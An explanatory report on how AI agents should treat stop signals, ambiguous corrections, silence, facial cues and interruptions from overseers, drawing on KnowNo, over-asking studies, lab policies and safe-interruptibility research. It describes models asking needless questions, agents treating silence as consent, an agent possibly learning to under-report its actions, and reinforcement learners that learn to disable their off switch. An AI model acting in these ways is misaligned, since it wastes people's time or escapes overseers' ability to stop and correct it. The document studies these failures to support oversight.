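Pausing to ask causes only a short delay if someone is there to answer, but if the overseer has gone to bed, the agent halts for an unknown length of time. Suppose each hour of delay adds 0.5 to the penalty for asking. After eight hours the total penalty is 5, the same as for a false stop, and the agent might as well have halted.

More generally, asking never has the lowest expected loss once c is above M × F / (M + F). That limit is about 4.8 with the first set of losses. For the reversible renaming it is about 1.4, and a delay of less than an hour would exceed it. An agent that expects its overseer to be away for a long time should therefore choose between continuing and halting. With the first set of losses, it should halt if p is above 4.8%.

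The agent usually won't know how long she will be away. In the meantime, it should hold off on any action that the signal might cover and that it couldn't reverse. It can still do work that changes nothing, such as comparing each remaining draft in the shared folder with its supposed duplicate. If one of the drafts contains a colleague's edits, the agent may have its answer. It could also continue a separate task that "wait" couldn't plausibly cover, such as a summary she asked for that morning.

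The question should also make sense to someone who reads it hours later on a phone. If the agent only asked "Should I continue?", she would have to reread the whole record before answering. A better message would list which deletions the agent has paused, what it has already deleted, and what would happen after each answer. If she doesn't reply, the agent still has no permission to resume the deletions.

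Some pauses do more harm the longer they last. If a half-finished migration is keeping a website offline, the agent may have to reverse the work instead of holding it in place. Reversing is itself an action the overseer might not want, which is another reason to agree before the job starts on what the agent should do if nobody answers. OpenAI's Model Spec requires every agreed scope of work to include a "shutdown timer", after which the model takes no further action until someone confirms a new scope. The timer limits how long an agent can act on old instructions, though it would also have to allow for work that is unsafe to abandon.

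### How KnowNo decides when to ask

The cost rule needs a value for p, and language models often assign high probability to wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Its method is called KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". KnowNo deals with unclear instructions, but an agent could treat the possible readings of a correction such as "wait" in the same way.

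In their main example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The robot goes through four steps:

1. A language model proposes four different next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal one in. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids a bias against options that take more words to describe.
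3. The software discards every option with a score below a cut-off.
4. If only one option survives, the robot carries it out. If more than one survives, the robot asks a person to choose among them.

The cut-off comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the right option in each. For each scenario, they calculated 1 minus the model's score for the right option, which is high when the model rated that option unlikely. To keep the right option at least 85% of the time, the basic version of the method takes the 341st smallest of these 400 values, called q̂. The robot then keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.

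Suppose q̂ is 0.9, so the cut-off is 0.1. If the plastic bowl scores 0.6, the metal bowl 0.3 and nothing else more than 0.05, both bowls pass the cut-off and the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl scores 0.95, only that option passes and the robot goes ahead.

The method comes with a guarantee:

P(the right option survives) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the error rate the user will accept, 0.15 in this example. If the person always chooses the right option when the robot offers it, the robot picks the wrong step only when the cut-off has removed the right one, so it picks correctly in at least 85% of new scenarios. The basic guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. They adjusted the cut-off so that the guarantee would hold, with 99% probability, for the set they did collect.

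The guarantee doesn't require the model's scores to be accurate. If they are poor, more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the letters D and E regardless of the question. The robot still met the 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of kitchen scenarios, compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

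| Test with a real robot | Completed the task without help | Completed the task with KnowNo | How often it asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | 51% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Sorting toy food to a person's taste, target 75% | 38% | 74% | 92% of trials |

The kitchen robot chose the right step 87% of the time, but it completed fewer tasks than its target because it sometimes failed to carry that step out. In both tests, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that added options until their combined score was high enough. When tuned to choose correctly about as often as KnowNo, the simpler method asked for help in 81% of the kitchen tasks and in every sorting trial.

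These results come from 2023 models, and a current model should be able to rule out more of the wrong options. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) cites three later projects on parts of the problem. In 2025, Min and colleagues trained agents to request help only when they needed it, within a fixed budget. In 2026, Padhi and colleagues applied conformal methods to the individual steps of language-model agents, and Petrova and Kovalev adjusted a model's internal activity so that it asked more readily about ambiguous instructions.

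KnowNo would be only a partial answer for corrections, because it counts the remaining options without weighing how serious a mistake would be. A robot that can't tell which of two napkins someone wants will ask, even if the choice hardly matters to them. The guarantee allows a 15% error rate, and a wrong napkin counts the same as a metal bowl in the microwave. Ren and colleagues extend the method to cases with several acceptable options, such as bringing either of two soft drinks, but an agent would still need the rule about weighing consequences to separate a trivial error from a serious one.

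The guarantee also holds only on average, for scenarios drawn from the same mix as the calibration examples. Messages from frightened people are rare in ordinary use, so an agent could reach 85% overall and still misread most of them. Collecting enough examples of panic to calibrate on would be difficult, and people who know they are in an exercise may not write as they would in an emergency.

The third limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the person has to answer correctly. The cost rule also assumes this, and relaxing the assumption changes the result a good deal. If the overseer gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and the losses are 100, 5 and 1, the agent should ask only when p is between 1.3% and 38%. Above 38% it should halt without asking, because the potential harm from a mistaken "yes, go ahead" makes asking riskier than halting.

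### Questions that nobody needed

An overseer is more likely to answer carelessly if most of the agent's questions have obvious answers. In October 2026, Zavattari and colleagues reported on small language models that ask such questions most of the time. In one example, a user asks an agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam.

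The tests used a deliberately simple workspace. In each one, the model received a one-line request and three items, and had to either act on one item or ask one question. Every request appeared twice with the same wording, once with items that left only one possible target and once with items that made the request ambiguous. Any difference in how often the model asked therefore had to come from the items, not the phrasing.

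A fixed program stood in for the overseer. It had a record of which item each clear request referred to, so it could detect a needless question and supply the action the model should have taken. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of an independent human annotator on a sample of 60 tests. The two agreed closely, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

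According to the paper's introduction, models asked needless questions on 82–93% of clear requests. That range fits four of the five model families in the study, which did so on 84% to 90% of clear requests in the initial tests. The fifth, Microsoft's Phi-4, did so on roughly a third.

These figures don't show how often agents in general ask too much. The researchers screened 13 model families and kept only those that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests, so that they could compare the two. Three excluded families asked about every clear request. Two others almost never asked, and one of these acted on all 100 ambiguous requests and chose the wrong item in 62. The models in the five families they kept were also small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Claude Code, which runs on much larger models, asked clarifying questions in only about 3% of turns in the Stanford data.

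The study is more informative about why the questions occur. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. In four of the families, a probe could detect that a request was clear even when the model went on to ask about it. In the two families where the researchers tried altering that activity, doing so removed almost none of the questions. Better detection of ambiguity would therefore probably not have helped these models, because the information was already present in their internal activity and didn't affect what they did. Phi-4's needless questions, by contrast, tended to come when its internal activity suggested real uncertainty.

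The researchers tried the most obvious remedy, telling Qwen2.5-3B, one of the five models, not to ask unnecessary questions, but the simulated overseer then had to intervene slightly more often in one run and noticeably more often in the other two.

A more selective method worked much better on the same model. The software used one probe to judge whether the request was clear and another whether the model was about to ask a question. When the probes indicated both, the software adjusted the model's internal activity to push it towards acting. Over three runs of 200 tests, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and the model still asked nearly all of its useful questions.

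However, the model also acted without asking on a few more of the ambiguous requests, up from 8 to 11 in the first run. The study's measure of the overseer's burden counts this error the same as a needless question, but the cost rule wouldn't. If one of those three extra guesses had deleted the wrong file, its loss of 100 would have outweighed the roughly 70 questions the method saved.

Retraining the models on the overseer's corrections carried a similar risk. It usually reduced needless questions without much loss elsewhere, but on Qwen2.5-3B it also removed more useful questions than the researchers' limit allowed. A narrower form of retraining made Gemma 2 2B stop asking questions altogether, even when requests were ambiguous. Anyone who trains an agent to ask less therefore needs to test it on cases where it should ask.

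Models also asked needless questions when the software didn't show them what they had already asked. In early tests, three models asked a reasonable question, received an answer and then asked again in 45% to 67% of cases, because the answer they saw had nothing to refer to. When the researchers added the earlier question to the record, the repetition disappeared in both of the models they retested. Context compaction could cause the same fault in a long-running agent if the summary kept an overseer's "yes" but dropped what she was agreeing to.

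### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave, and both documents address stopping. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had released a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop an action. This applies even if Claude "is confident in its reasoning".

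That provision covers the weakness in the cost rule, which lets an agent carry on when it badly underestimates p. Under the constitution, being confident that an overseer is mistaken doesn't entitle Claude to work around her instruction. Anthropic regards pausing or stopping as an important safety mechanism that is rarely harmful. That is probably right for most tasks, but stopping with the migration half finished is an exception that a developer would have to plan for.

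OpenAI's Model Spec covers stopping as part of an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for clarification or approval. If the model passes work to other agents, it must ensure they also respect later changes, "including stop-work requests". The model also must not make avoiding shutdown a goal of its own.

OpenAI's guidance on asking is close to the cost rule. It says that an agent unsure what its user wants should "err on the side of caution, minimizing expected irreversible costs". When an instruction looks like a mistake or its origin is unclear, the agent should lean towards asking before doing anything that could cause harm. But it should also avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions", and OpenAI warns that constant requests for confirmation could teach people to approve everything automatically.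 A question that prevents a little harm now may therefore make the overseer's later answers less reliable.

One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the job Summer Yue gave OpenClaw. A user asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the model offers to show the user a list before unsubscribing from anything, and to archive the old emails instead of deleting them. Deletion might be permanent, but the user can easily restore archived emails, so the model would have less to ask about once the work began.

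The documents differ in how much they spell out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework, and the Spec's rules include timers, records of scope and worked examples. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, arguing that rules often fail to cover the situation at hand. It relies more on rules when errors are severe or the model's judgement may not be reliable enough. An explicit stop fits that description well. Whether to interrupt someone to ask about an ambiguous "wait" is closer to the everyday decisions that Anthropic prefers to leave to judgement, so Claude's behaviour there is harder to predict from general principles.

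OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists changes concerning teenagers, false premises, older models and clarity about what a model can do. None of these changes deals with stopping or asking, although the notes also mention small changes without describing them. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

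Neither document calls for the agent in the shared folder to simply obey a colleague who typed "wait" because her own files were disappearing. Anthropic limits its provision to people with the appropriate authority, and says that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever any individual user wants. OpenAI ranks instructions by source and gives no authority to text that the agent finds in a document. The colleague's message is still good evidence that something may be wrong, and the agent could pause the deletions while it asks the overseer about them.

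## Tone, silence and unfinished messages

Overseers sometimes sigh, frown, murmur "mm-hm", say nothing or stop mid-sentence, and the four views disagree about whether an agent should respond to any of this. Supporters of fixed commands would have the agent ignore all of it, because none of it is on the list of commands. Someone who treats corrections as evidence would use a frown if people frown more when an agent goes wrong. On the message view, a frown counts for less, since the overseer may not have meant to communicate anything. Someone who favours asking would want to know whether a frown justifies a question.

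A signal's strength depends on how much more often it occurs when the overseer wants a change than when she doesn't. If she frowns at her screen all day, a frown while the agent is deleting something is no evidence that she objects to the deletion.

### Faces

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an agent could learn from the faces of people watching it. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research, so that nobody would try to teach the taxi by pulling faces.

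Six of the researchers first tried to read the faces themselves. They watched each recording beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is the right order, −1 is the reverse and guessing averages 0. Only one, who scored 0.57, did clearly better than chance, and another scored −0.18.

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from face and head movements which of the three events had just happened. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance on recordings not used in training. In a live test, ten new people each watched a taxi that changed its driving in response to their faces. Nine of the ten taxis scored better than one driving at random, and seven ended up giving the most weight to a hypothesis about the objects that led to the best driving.

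The network also worked to some extent on a different task, in which a robot arm sorted cans into a recycling bin. Its ranking of eight recorded runs scored 0.70 on the same scale when the researchers combined the reactions of all the participants who had watched the robot. That is a good result, but an agent with one overseer can't combine reactions from many people.

The design made faces unusually easy to interpret because the taxi was the only thing to watch and only three things could happen to it. An overseer at work may be frowning at something unrelated to the agent, such as an email in another window. As Cui and colleagues acknowledge, a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and a reaction can come before or after the event that caused it. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) describes people who smiled and nodded when a robot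 was right and frowned or looked away when it was wrong. But some people were much more expressive than others, and some reactions didn't fit the pattern.

Unreliable reactions can still be useful when an agent learns from many of them. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), software decoded the reactions of 12 people, with only moderate accuracy for some of them. Agents that learned from these reactions still did much better than agents that had only sparse rewards. They did best late in training, after 100,000 steps or more, when many of the errors could have cancelled out. An agent deciding whether to delete the next file has only one reaction to go on, so other reactions can't cancel out an error in reading it.

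Even if the agent reads the frown correctly, it doesn't learn what to do instead. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) compares several kinds of typed feedback, and the hardest to learn from was a rejection that gave no hint of what the shopper would prefer. A frown is usually that kind of rejection, so it could justify at most a closer look at the current step.

### Frustration in text

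On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, part of the code searches users' prompts to Claude Code for swear words, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was negative. The search compares text with fixed patterns, without using a language model.

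Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's request for comment, but Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied to a developer who had posted about the code. Futurism's *Rage Counter* quotes him saying that the matches appear on a dashboard and are one of the signals the team uses "to figure out if people are having a good experience". Two outside developers who read the code concluded that a match doesn't change how Claude Code behaves.

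Swearing is a crude signal of frustration, but a company can sensibly use it to check whether frustration rose after a new release. The company can tolerate many misread prompts if it misreads them at about the same rate each time. An agent that halted whenever a user swore, however, would stop needlessly when people swore at their own typing or at good news. It would also miss people who stay polite under pressure, such as Summer Yue, whose messages to OpenClaw contained no swear words or insults.

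Language models can also look for complaints in ordinary wording, but an older model did this badly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to find the user messages that contained feedback in over 100 conversations they had labelled by hand. It found 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. GPT-5.4 did better at spotting pushback in the Stanford coding sessions, but its error rate of about one in six is still high for a signal that could halt a job.

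Detecting a complaint is often easier than working out what it means. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, a framework for handling agents' errors, give the example of a student who tells a music tutoring agent "this is too slow". The student may mean the playback speed, the pace of the lessons or the timing of a segment. Zhou and colleagues think the agent can't proceed safely until it knows which. That seems too strict for music, since the agent could play the piece a little faster and see whether the student objects.

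Guessing would be riskier in the shared folder. If the overseer says "this is too slow", she may want the agent to work faster, do a smaller job or give up. The agent could save time by no longer comparing each draft with its supposed duplicate, or by deleting files without asking, but she hasn't agreed to either. It could reasonably look for a faster way to make the same checks, and ask her before dropping any.

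An agent can't rely on people to phrase complaints as commands. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) describes 104 pairs of people who played a game in which one taught the other by sending messages. Teachers evaluated the learner's play in 63% of rounds and described what was good or bad in 34%, but gave direct instructions in only 6%. Instructions were unusually hard to write in this game because the teacher would have had to spell out a whole route, so commands are probably more common when people supervise software.

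### Silence

Dog trainers who use treats often just withhold the treat when the dog gets something wrong, while trainers who only scold say nothing when the dog gets it right. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues built learning software that accounts for these habits (*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*).

Their participants taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the field, the dog moved in one of four directions, and the participant could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted participants by whether they responded to more than half of the correct moves and to more than half of the wrong ones. They reported the results as numbers of participants, but in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, a longer account of the work, Loftin,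 Peng and colleagues (2015) count training sessions, some of which involved the same person.

Their model gives the probability of silence after each kind of move:

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋

P(silence | wrong) = ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋

ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges the move. μ₊ is the chance that she stays silent when she thinks the move was correct, and μ₋ is the chance that she stays silent when she thinks it was wrong. The last column below assumes that the move was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, that ε is 0.1, and that each μ is either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on the trainer's habit.

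| Trainer's habit | Sessions | Chance the move was correct, given silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards correct moves, ignores wrong ones | 125 | 18% |
| Responds to both | 93 | 50% |
| Punishes wrong moves, ignores correct ones | 6 | 82% |
| Seldom responds | 3 | 50% |

An agent that doesn't know what a trainer's silence means can work it out from moves it already understands. If explicit feedback has taught it which way to run for some of the rats, it can check whether the trainer tended to stay silent after correct or wrong moves there, then interpret silence about the other rats the same way. In a study with 43 participants, 26 of whom finished training at least one dog, software that did this learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that assumed everyone responds to both correct and wrong moves. The advantage appeared only late in training, because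 the software needed some explicit feedback before it could interpret the silences.

These proportions probably don't carry over to software agents. Many of the participants were amateur dog trainers, who were more likely than others to rely on rewards. People who supervise agents seem to behave more like the small group that punishes, since they usually let a good step pass and speak up about a bad one. Their habits may also change. MacGlashan and colleagues consider it a useful strategy for a trainer to give less praise for an action once the learner has mastered it. Silence after that action would then suggest a mistake in the first week but nothing unusual in the fourth.

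An overseer may also be silent because she isn't there, which matters most when the agent has asked for approval. Suppose the agent asks whether it may delete two drafts, and puts the chance that she would object at 20%. There is a 50% chance that she is away. If she is there, she answers 90% of the time, whether or not she objects. Silence is then equally likely whether or not she would object, so the chance that she would object remains 20%.

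Now suppose the agent knows that, when she is there, she answers 90% of the requests she objects to but only 10% of those she is happy with. Her silence then lowers the chance that she objects from 20% to 13%. If the agent also knew that she was at her desk and had read the request, the chance would fall to about 3%. That is still above the 1% threshold calculated earlier for deleting files without asking.

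An overseer can settle in advance what her silence means by saying "if I don't answer within ten minutes, go ahead". The permission then comes from her instruction, and her silence only meets its condition. Without such an instruction, an agent that treats silence as consent is following a rule it made up, and it would act without approval most often under the overseers who pay the least attention.

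### "Mm-hm", side talk and half-sentences

A voice agent has to interpret sounds while it is talking. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which speech overlapped in more than 40% of conversational turns. Much of this overlap isn't an attempt to interrupt. Listeners use backchannels, the linguistic term for responses like "mm-hm" or "yeah", to show that they are following.

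Voice systems use different methods to tell requests from other speech. Freeze-Omni, an open-source system, takes in speech in short chunks and uses a separate classifier to manage turns. Moshi, also open-source, models both sides of the conversation together and learns from this when to speak. Both kinds of system can use the words, since "wait, I want to" starts a request and "mm-hm" doesn't. They can also use the sound, since a voice from across the room is quieter and has more echo.

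Lin and colleagues played synthetic speech to five systems while the systems were talking. The speech consisted of 200 interruptions, 99 backchannels, 100 remarks by the user to someone else, such as "Hey Grandma, I'm fine", and 100 clips of background speech in another voice. GPT-4o then judged from a transcript whether the system had addressed the new speech, continued what it was saying, asked for a repeat, or done none of these.

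| System | Addressed a real interruption | Carried on after a backchannel | Carried on when the user spoke to someone else | Carried on over background talk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Moshi | 50% | 6% | 19% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% |
| Amazon Nova Sonic | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

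None of the five systems did well on everything. GPT-4o Realtime addressed more real interruptions than any other system, but it also replied to 91% of the remarks the user made to someone else. Nova Sonic ignored nearly all speech that wasn't meant for it, but it also ignored most real interruptions. If an overseer interrupted 10 times a day and spoke to colleagues 30 times, then at these rates GPT-4o Realtime would respond to about 8 interruptions and 27 side remarks, and Nova Sonic would respond to about 2 interruptions and 3 side remarks.

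These systems date from 2024 and early 2025, and the speech was synthetic, so the table is a poor guide to how products behave in late 2026. The tests are still in use. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) evaluates a new voice model on all four, and *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) uses the ones for interruptions and backchannels. The successor benchmark, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), scores systems over a whole conversation instead of a single overlap.

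GPT-4o Realtime went quiet about 0.2 seconds after any sound began, including a backchannel (a short listener response such as "mm-hm"), and after a backchannel it usually continued what it had been saying. An agent could similarly hold its next deletion as soon as it hears a voice, then decide whether the voice meant anything. But in 25% of the backchannel tests the system said something irrelevant or fell silent, so a brief halt is harmless only if the agent reliably resumes what it was doing.

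The benchmark measures only speech, and an agent that stops talking may still be deleting files. A backchannel is also easy to mistake for consent. If the agent says "next I'll empty the archive" and the overseer murmurs "mm-hm", she is inviting it to go on talking and may not have taken in what it is about to do. The same sound right after "shall I empty the archive?" is an answer, but the agent might want a clearer one before taking a step it can't undo.

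People also stop mid-sentence. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* summarises the original version of the benchmark, which measured how often a system starts talking when the user has only paused. When an agent can take actions, the harm from responding too early depends on what the user was going to say. An agent that receives "Don't delete the" has enough reason to hold every deletion until the rest arrives. It also shouldn't delete anything after receiving only "Go ahead and delete the", because the next words might be "duplicates, but leave March alone".

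### Feedback in chat logs

Developers can also look for corrections afterwards in records of ordinary conversations and train the next model on them. Signals too weak to guide one decision might still be useful in large numbers, as they were for the agents that learned from decoded reactions. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on two public collections of conversations, one from a site where people compare chatbots and one from a free GPT service.

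Feedback made up more than half of users' messages in the later parts of long conversations. Most of the feedback was negative. Praise was rare and a poor guide to good behaviour. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found users thanking the model for answering requests it should have refused.

Complaints were more promising because they often explain what was wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, once using the complaint and once using only the original request. In the chatbot comparison data, a scoring model rated the version that used the complaint higher only 48% of the time, even when it was also given the complaint.

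They then trained two small models on the rewritten answers. One of them, Vicuna-7B, scored 6.86 out of 10 on a test of short questions when trained on answers based on complaints from the GPT service, compared with 6.38 when trained on answers written without using the complaints. On a harder test of longer, more detailed requests, it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without them, compared with 26.0 before any training. Using the complaints lowered the score on the harder test for both models and both collections.

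Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason is the harder test's clear, detailed instructions, which a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow less closely. Better guessing would not make up for that in an agent whose overseer had written "don't delete anything until I tell you to". Another likely reason is that the training examples were labelled automatically, so some messages labelled as complaints probably weren't. The models are also old and small, and newer ones may learn more from the same logs.

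People's behavior in a conversation can mislead developers even when the software measures it perfectly. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) reports that training a chatbot to keep conversations going tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, while training it on signs of joy or positive feeling tended to reduce them. Similarly, an agent trained to draw fewer complaints could learn to report less of what it does.

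### An unequal rule for weak signals

The evidence suggests that facial expressions, tone and silence carry a little information. One way to use these weak signals safely is to let them make the agent more careful or prompt it to ask a question, but never let them expand what it is allowed to do. For example, an agent could delay a deletion because its overseer frowned, but it couldn't treat a smile as permission to delete.

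The consequences of error support this. In the earlier case, the agent may delete a file without asking only if the chance of an objection is below 1%. Suppose that chance starts at 0.8% and the overseer frowns, which she does three times as often when she objects as when she doesn't. The chance rises to 2.4%, so the agent should ask. Suppose instead that the chance starts at 20% and she smiles, which she does three times as often when she doesn't object as when she does. The chance falls only to about 8%, so the agent still has to ask. To bring it below 1%, the smile would have to be about 25 times as common when she doesn't object, and no research on faces suggests that any expression is that reliable.

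This arithmetic doesn't quite justify the word "never", because three separate smiles would multiply to a factor of 27. But the smiles may not be separate evidence, since all three could come from one funny message on her phone. The agent also estimates the factor itself, and an agent trained to finish jobs may overrate signs of approval. An overseer who wants to give permission can do so with one word, so the agent loses little by waiting.

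One objection is that people could halt work without meaning to. In the office example, if the agent abandoned its work after each of the 27 side remarks, at a loss of 5 each, the losses would total 135 in a day, more than the 100 lost from a missed stop during a deletion. Asking a question each time would lose 27, and the overseer would soon start answering without reading.

The objection rules out stopping or asking a question at every weak signal, but it is much less damaging to the case for a short pause. At 0.1 each, 27 pauses add up to 2.7. Pausing before a deletion would be worthwhile if even one remark in several hundred was a real objection and the overseer used the pause to say so. The agent could ignore the remark during work that is easy to reverse, and if even a short halt would do harm, it could wait for a safe point. It can also become more careful without halting, for example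 by archiving drafts for the next few minutes instead of deleting them.

When an agent pauses because its overseer sighed, the pause has to end by itself. She had already allowed the work and a sigh doesn't withdraw her permission, so the agent can resume without treating her silence as consent or gaining any new authority. After a clear "wait", it would need her to say that it could go on. Some sighs will be real objections that she never puts into words, and the agent will then go back to doing something she dislikes.

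Watching for weak signals has drawbacks even if the agent only pauses in response. The overseer has to put up with a camera or an open microphone, and may feel that she has to control her face at her own desk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned Scientific American that a signal a company collects for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product without users' consent. Cui and colleagues also caution that their method may work less well for people who are poorly represented in its training data. An overseer with an impassive face would get fewer pauses than an expressive one, though both would still need a stop button.

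## How much an interruption proves

Suppose the overseer of the shared folder presses stop three times in one afternoon, each time as the agent is deleting a file from the March folder, and the agent halts each time. By the next morning, the agent may have concluded that the March files matter to her, or only that it rarely gets to finish its work there. It may also have learned nothing from the stops and start again at the top of its list.

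Some researchers have argued that an agent should learn nothing from a press of the stop key, because an agent that learns from interruptions may learn to avoid them. This can seem like bad design, since pressing the key is a much clearer signal than a sigh.

### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, works out this position for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to favour actions that earn more. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, presented their work as a new approach to corrigibility in a 2016 note, *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"*.

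"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, a trip then earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does. A robot that treats these rescues as part of the job will therefore stay inside, even though its owner would rather it fetched boxes. In another setting, the same kind of learning could lead a robot to disable its stop button.

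Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in the world. It has three parts:

- **The interruption function, I,** gives a number from 0 to 1 for how far the situation calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when an operator has sent the stop signal.
- **The probability of obeying, θ,** is the chance that the agent acts on a full signal.
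- **The interruption policy, πᴵᴺᵀ,** is what the agent does while interrupted, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the probability that it takes action a is:

P(a) = θ × I × πᴵᴺᵀ(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

θ starts below 1 and rises towards it, so the agent sometimes ignores the button. Otherwise, a robot that an operator always stopped at the warehouse door would never find out what it could earn outside. One rule that works sets θ to 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the agent obeys 90% of stop signals on its hundredth visit and 99% on its ten-thousandth. With c at 0.01, it obeys 99% from the first visit but explores more slowly. Ignoring even 1% of stop signals would be too much for an agent that deletes email, so a developer would probably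 want a separate stop control that always works.

An agent is safely interruptible if its ordinary policy ends up as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions, however often people interrupted it while it was learning. It then has no learned reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

The argument assumes that the designers have already given the agent a correct reward function. If they have, the agent can learn nothing about the task from an interruption. The rain, for example, was a reason to interrupt that had nothing to do with the value of fetching boxes. But someone who types a one-line request to a software agent has given it much less than that. In the survey of developers described earlier, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way.

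### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa doesn't

Whether an agent is safely interruptible can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. After each step, both move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the value of the next situation, s′:

- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)
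- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually took next

γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning considers the best action available next, even if an operator forced a different one. Sarsa uses whatever happened, including the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it draw a′ from its ordinary policy instead, and they call the result Safe Sarsa.

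The table applies the three rules to the robot's decision to go outside, ignoring γ and assuming that the robot has learned what each action earns.

| Algorithm | Next action it considers | Value of going outside | Compared with 0.6 for staying in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Carrying a box | 1 | Goes out |
| Sarsa | Carrying a box or shutting down, half the time each | 0.5 | Stays in |
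| Safe Sarsa | Carrying a box | 1 | Goes out |

Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether its learning target includes the change that the supervisor made. Orseau and Armstrong's proof relies on Q-learning being off-policy, which means it can learn about one policy while following another. But Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the division between off-policy and on-policy algorithms doesn't predict which ones ignore interruptions. A version of Sarsa that draws the next action from its own policy learns on-policy, yet it ignores interruptions as Q-learning does.

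One study trained four algorithms on two small grid tasks. In one task, a supervisor might stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves would then be random.

| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using its own policy's next action | No | Yes |
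| Sarsa, using the action that occurred | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so anything that affects total reward influences which policies they keep. No algorithm did well on both tasks. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions treats the supervisor's interference and the whisky's the same way, because both replace the action it chose. Developers can get good behaviour in both cases only if they decide beforehand which changes the agent should treat as facts about the world.

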